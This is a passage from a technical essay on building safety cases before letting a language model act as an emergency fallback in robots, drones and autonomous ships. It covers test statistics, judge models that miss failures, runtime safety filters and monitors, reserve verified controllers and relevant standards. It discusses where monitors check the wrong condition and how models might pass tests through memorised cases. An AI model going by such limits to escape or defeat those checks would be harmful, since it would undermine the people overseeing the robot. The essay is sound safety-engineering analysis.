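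People can review those 109 cases and remove the false alarms, but they won't see the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no recorded failures rises from 3/n to 6/n. A judge may also share the fallback's blind spots and so record a dangerous choice as a success.

Halba and colleagues reduced this risk by using a judge model from a different company to grade the diagnoses and ordinary code to grade the decision to continue or abort. Code can also check for collisions, missed deadlines and whether the robot reached its recovery set. Judging whether a landing site was sensible requires a person or a model. Choromanski and colleagues used people to score their videos.

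### Cases the model may have seen before

A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the case. Halba and colleagues' underwater fault, for example, is based on an accident described in a 2015 research paper, which a model's training data could include. Knowledge of past accidents is useful in a fallback controller, but a good score on a published accident is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

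Engineers can make memorised answers less useful by changing details that affect the right decision. A model that has memorised "the battery slid forward" still has to work out whether the vehicle in the test can level off. Engineers can also write new cases and keep them private. Once a team uses the results to improve the system, for example by rewriting its prompt, it needs new cases to test whether the change helped.

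## What safety argument could justify giving the model authority?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers use it to connect test results to a decision. A test can show that a fallback fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands of a certain kind, but the safety case must also explain why that rate is low enough and why the demands the robot actually meets will be of that kind.

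Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the three parts of a safety case. The claims list the losses to prevent and how often each may occur. The evidence covers the system, its design and its development. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims.

For a warehouse cart, the claim might be that the cart hits a wall less than once in a million hours, and the evidence might be brake tests and a proof of the rule that switches to the brakes. The argument also needs a step connecting the evidence to the claim, which is that the floors in this building grip at least as well as the test floor. If someone spills oil, the tests and the proof are still correct, but that step is false and the claim no longer follows.

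Six arguments could support giving a language model authority in off-nominal situations. They rest on different premises, so evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

### Every option is already safe

If conventional software checks every manoeuvre before the model can choose it, even the worst choice is safe. The safety claim is then about the planner, which engineers can analyse, so nobody has to explain how the model works. AESOP's theorem has this form. An engineer can test the argument by replacing the model with a random number generator. The argument holds if the robot becomes less useful but no more dangerous.

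The random number generator would sometimes send the aircraft above the burning roof into the fire, because the planner checks for collisions but not for flames. The designer added the model to supply the missing check. If every option is safe, the model makes the robot more useful but no safer. If some options are dangerous in ways that only the model can recognise, the safety case depends on the model's judgement and must include evidence for it.

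Safe options can also add up to an unsafe sequence. A drone can safely hover for 30 seconds, but if the model chooses to hover 40 times in a row, the drone needs 20 minutes of battery. The claim therefore has to cover repeated choices.

### A filter stops unsafe commands

With a safety filter, the model can propose any action, and the filter changes those that would break a limit. This argument still holds when the model changes, so a company could update its language model every month without revisiting this part of the safety case. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance, such as a safety filter, should increase confidence in a system's safety, not replace all confidence in the controller itself.

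The premise most likely to fail is that the filter's model of the robot is still accurate. Physical damage can leave the robot unable to stop in time whatever command it receives, like the cart on the wet floor.

A monitoring system can also check the wrong condition. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines on a 2005 flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was generating correct pump commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

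Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties of the whole system, such as whether the fuel is where the engines need it. For a delivery drone, it is better to monitor whether the drone has enough battery to reach a landing site than whether the planner returned a valid path.

### The model seldom fails

Engineers can also treat the model as a black box and measure how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 demands, provided that the tests represent real use and every test result is judged correctly.

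An engineer can try to meet both conditions for a known fault, such as a weight that slides forward in an underwater vehicle. For emergencies that nobody foresaw, there is no way to show that the tests resemble them, and a small doubt about this can outweigh a great deal of testing. Littlewood and Rushby write an assessor's probability of failure as

C + (1 − C) × D

They use C for doubts about the safety requirements and about hazards that affect the whole system, and D for the failure probability if those doubts are unfounded. The same formula works for doubts about the tests. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, so D is at most about 0.001, and the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests do not resemble real emergencies. If the engineer cautiously assumes that the model would always fail in that case, the total failure probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. Passing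 ten times as many tests would lower it only to about 1.0%.

British assessors commonly apply a claim limit for this reason. They do not accept a claim that any system's failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, however good the evidence looks.

### The model fails in different cases

A model with a mediocre overall record could still be a good fallback if its failures seldom overlap with the nominal controller's, as in the joint-failure example. The safety argument therefore has to show that this overlap is small, using evidence from cases in which the controller has already failed. A mature robot produces few such cases, and engineers fix many of them as they appear. The remaining cases are the unforeseen ones, for which the overlap is unknown. A difference in design does not show that the overlap is small either, since a planner and a language model may share a camera.

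### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid measuring the overlap, but only for a backup simple enough that it might have no design faults. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

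They call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect channel, in their sense, never has a dangerous design failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the main channel's failure on demand and p_B the probability that the backup is not perfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof is short:

- Both channels can fail on a demand only if the main one fails and the backup is imperfect.
- To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does.
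- Perfection is a fixed property of the backup and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the main channel fails on a hard demand, this reveals nothing about whether the backup is perfect, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The formula has no covariance term, unlike the one for two ordinary programs. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add 1 in 100,000 for causes that could make both channels fail, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. The total is about 1 failure in 50,000 demands.

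An assessor will not know p_A and p_B exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo later showed how to combine the doubts about the two values. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for p_B, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

A language model does not fit the role of the backup. A single dangerous failure in final testing shows that a backup is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require engineers to replace the whole channel. GPT-5.5 made 25 wrong decisions in 120 underwater trials. Once an assessor knows that the backup is imperfect, p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A. The model may still rescue the robot in many cases, but those rescues do not lower the bound.

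Relaxing the definition of perfection helps little. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the method to "quasi-perfect" channels, whose failure rate is practically zero. No test of a language model on a robot comes close to showing a failure rate that low.

The model could take the other role, as the complex channel with a simple backup. If the model failed on 1 in 10 demands and an emergency brake had a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the product would be 1 in 1,000. This role demands much less of a language model, because the safety argument relies mostly on the brake. But the brake must be able to make the robot safe by itself. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* summarises the method and lists at least one guaranteed safe state among its conditions.

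### The model does better than the real alternative

The last argument compares the model with what the robot would otherwise do. If stopping leads to serious trouble in 30% of emergencies of a certain kind and using the model does in 10%, the model is an improvement, even though neither rate seems safe. This comparison also needs fewer tests, since about 60 of each option would usually reveal a difference that large, while showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

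A safety argument has to compare the model with the best realistic alternative. In Ceder and colleagues' warehouse study, the language model did far better than doing nothing and slightly worse than rules written by an engineer. Comparing it with a remote human is harder, because an operator watching one vessel performs better than one watching three.

The safety argument also has to account for harm the model causes by acting when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby calculate this harm separately because it does not shrink when real emergencies are rare. Suppose an air taxi's detector raises one false alarm every eight hours, and the model responds to 10% of harmless alarms with an emergency landing, as GPT-4 did in the air taxi test. The aircraft would make a needless landing every 80 hours on average. If a real emergency occurs every 1,000 hours, that is 12 or 13 needless landings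 for each real emergency.

Showing that the model is safer than a bad alternative may still not be enough. Some safety cases claim that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which obliges the company to consider other measures too, such as fitting a parachute or choosing a different route.

### Chaining certified layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose dividing the safety claim among three layers of checks. They argue that no single check can cover everything, because some of the necessary information becomes available only later. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods:

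- The user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to check that the robot is within its operational design domain. If one room is closed for a clinical procedure, it blocks that visit.
- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It holds the robot back when a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm.

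Each layer comes with a contract, which gives the probability that the layer does its job if its assumptions hold. The robot counts as safe only if all three do. If the probabilities are p_U, p_O and p_F, then

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If three layers each work 99.9% of the time, all three work at least 99.7% of the time, even if their failures are related. To show with this bound that the robot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, we would have to show that each layer fails on fewer than 1 in 3,000, which takes about 9,000 failure-free tests per layer.

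The exact probability that all three layers work is the product of the probability that the user layer works, the probability that the operational layer works given that the user layer did, and the probability that the functional layer works given that both others did. This calculation can give a better figure, but engineers have to measure the conditional probabilities.

One of the paper's other bounds is wrong as printed. It adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but it should also subtract the probability that all three fail together. Suppose all three layers depend on one language model and fail exactly when it does, in 1% of cases. The true probability of safety is 99%, but the printed formula gives 0.99 × 3 − 2 + 3 × 0.01, which is 100%.

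The general approach is still useful because it requires engineers to state what each check assumes. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing. Nobody can calculate the probabilities for a language model in advance, and they are hard to measure because each step depends on earlier steps. The figures also become outdated when the surroundings or the model change.

A more basic difficulty is that the guarantee for the model's plan ends when the robot leaves its operational design domain, which is often when a language-model fallback would take over. At that point, the operational layer restricts the plan, hands control to a person or brings the robot to a minimal risk condition.

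### Keeping a verified controller in reserve

The research agenda from Zheng and colleagues separates a language model's capability from its authority. The model may interpret scenes and propose plans, but it can influence the robot only while a monitor confirms that the assumptions behind its use still hold. Otherwise, a verified controller takes over and brakes, hovers, slows down or aborts the mission. This preserves the ordering of the Simplex architecture, in which the simplest and best-understood component is the last resort.

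The agenda also calls for continuous assurance cases, which engineers update as the robot works. Each claim would stay linked to its evidence and to the conditions under which that evidence is valid. If a warehouse changes its lighting, for example, the robot may still be safe, but the data behind its alarm threshold may no longer apply. If a replacement component meets the same contract as the old one, engineers might have to recheck only that component. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, test statistics and field experience into one confidence score, because they are different kinds of evidence.

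This is a sensible default, though it is a research plan, not a tested system. It also does not resolve the hardest case, in which damage puts the robot outside the conditions for which engineers verified the reserve controller. For example, a hover mode verified with all motors working offers no guarantee after one fails.

### A warehouse robot that can wait

Consider a robot that has stopped because pallets block its aisle. A language model may tell it to replan, wait, turn, resume its route or call a person, as in Ceder and colleagues' system. The top claim is that giving the model this choice does not make an injury more likely. It depends on five smaller claims:

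| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The robot can stand still in the aisle without putting anyone at risk. | A site survey that marks fire exits and forklift lanes as no-stopping areas |
| The model can only choose from the list and cannot command the motors. | A design review, and tests that feed the software random and unreadable answers |
| A separate safety stop halts the robot before it hits anyone, whatever path it follows. | Brake tests with full loads on the real floors, and detection tests with people and forklifts |
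| No permitted path leads to a hazard that the safety stop cannot detect, such as a spill or an open loading dock. | A map of forbidden areas that the planner must obey, and a procedure for staff to update it |
| The robot calls a person after a fixed number of failed recoveries. | Tests of the counter and of the call |

None of these claims depends on how often the model is right. The case combines the arguments that every option is safe and that a filter blocks unsafe commands, and it would pass the test with the random number generator. The company can also replace the model without collecting most of this evidence again.

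The claim about the safety stop needs the most care. The MPC alone is not enough to support it, since one of the language model's simulated runs ended in a collision. A laser scanner wired directly to the brakes would support it better, and is simple enough to be a candidate for a possibly perfect channel.

The map of forbidden areas matters because someone may have put the pallets there on purpose, to keep people away from a spill. In that case, a robot that finds a way around them makes things worse. A collision check would not detect that the area is off limits, so the staff have to mark it on the map.

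A wrong answer from the model then wastes time. Suppose the robot gets stuck twice per shift. At the model's error rate of about 18%, someone would have to go and help it about once every three shifts. With the hand-written rules, which failed in 10% of layouts, someone would have to help once every five shifts. So the model can be safe to use even if there is little practical reason to use it. It would be most useful in situations that no rule covers, and the same five claims would support the robot's safety there too.

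### A drone over a crowd

Suppose a drone filming a concert is hovering 30 metres above the crowd when one of its motors starts to lose power. If the other motors can hold it up, it has time to fly away. But if its total thrust has fallen to 80% of its weight, it will reach the ground in about 5.5 seconds.

If the drone immediately accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², it can come down up to 27 metres away. If it first stays level for 1.7 seconds while a fast model answers, that limit falls to about 13 metres. A model that took 8.1 seconds would answer after the crash. These figures leave out air resistance and overstate how well the drone can steer, because a weak motor also unbalances it.

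The top claim would be that letting the model choose where the drone comes down keeps the risk of serious injury below an agreed limit. The supporting claims are much harder to establish than the warehouse ones:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where it breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drone can reach a place where it will not hit anyone. | A live map of the people below and of how far the drone can still fly | In the middle of a large crowd, there may be no such place. |
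| The drone moves as its planner predicts. | Flight tests with each motor at many power levels | The motor may lose more power while the planner is working. |
| A filter keeps the drone away from people. | A proof that a permitted command always exists | If every way down leads to people, no command is permitted. |
| The model answers in time. | A firm upper limit on its latency | Even 1.7 seconds halves the distance the drone can cover. |
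| The model chooses the least harmful place often enough. | Thousands of realistic tests of this emergency | Nobody can run them over real crowds, and a simulation would have to predict which way people run. |
| The motor fault does not also disable the model. | Tests with a shaking camera and an unsteady power supply | A failing motor can shake the camera and blur the images that the model needs. |

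The first row, where there is no safe place to land, undermines the most arguments. There is no list of safe options, the filter has nothing safe to fall back on, and the formula for a possibly perfect backup does not apply because it requires a guaranteed safe state. The measured failure rate and the claim of different failures no longer hold in the last two rows.

The only safety argument that still holds is the comparison with the real alternative, since steering towards a thinner part of the crowd is probably better than falling straight down. But a language model is not the obvious way to do that, because conventional software could count the people in the camera image and steer towards the emptiest spot in a fraction of a second. A parachute would slow the fall without any decision about where to land.

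The operator could make a better safety case by allowing the drone to fly only where it can reach a prepared landing site on reduced thrust. A VLM could suggest sites before the flight, as in Ganai and colleagues' system, and a person could check them and fence them off. The drone would then have a safe state again, and the argument would resemble the one for the warehouse robot.

Under this restriction, a drone at a height of 30 metres must stay within 27 metres of a site if it has to survive a drop to 80% thrust, and within 14 metres if it has to survive a drop to 60%. This would mean that the drone should not fly over much of a large crowd.

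### What rules and standards require

No major standard discussed here forbids language models, but several make it hard to use one as the final safeguard. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard on runtime assurance for aircraft, allows a complex function to lack full verification if a monitor can pass control to a more trustworthy recovery function. A language model fits this scheme as the complex function, not as the recovery function.

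IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. For protection that is needed no more than once a year, level 1 requires the probability of failure on demand to be below 1 in 10. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires a probability below 1 in 10,000.

A robot that runs continuously and calls its fallback once every 1,000 hours makes about nine calls a year, so the standard's hourly limits apply instead. Level 1 then allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, so the fallback would have to succeed on more than 99% of calls. A good test record is not enough, because the standard also covers how developers design and check the software. For levels 2 to 4, its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

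ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a car braking for a picture of a stop sign. Developers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, requires the developer of an autonomous product to write a safety case and update it with experience from the field. It does not prescribe a technology, so a developer could include a language model but would have to justify it.

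The rules for ships are newer. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* has applied as a voluntary code since 1 July 2026. Christensen and colleagues designed for a draft of this code. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

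Under the code, a ship that leaves its operational envelope (its overall capabilities and limits) should enter a predefined fallback state. The actions for entering and leaving that state should also be predefined and testable. A model that picks from a fixed set of short manoeuvres might satisfy this, but one that writes a new plan during the emergency would not. All software should also have a well-defined operational design domain, which is difficult to provide for a model meant to handle the unforeseen.

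If a ship goes beyond its fallback states, the company's contingency plans apply, and people may adjust them as needed. A human master remains responsible throughout. Crew or remote operators must always be ready to take over and have ample time to understand the situation. A model that explains the situation to them would fit these rules more easily than one that takes control.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that, under a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, most of the act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission has to add the relevant health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these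 should apply by 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change, because workers can be injured or killed if the AI protecting them fails.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of higher-risk products, according to a summary by the European Parliament. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers a language model whose weights are frozen before sale. In the warehouse case, the model probably falls outside the category anyway, because the laser scanner and the brakes perform the safety function. If the designer removed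 the scanner and relied on the model to avoid people, the model would perform that function itself.
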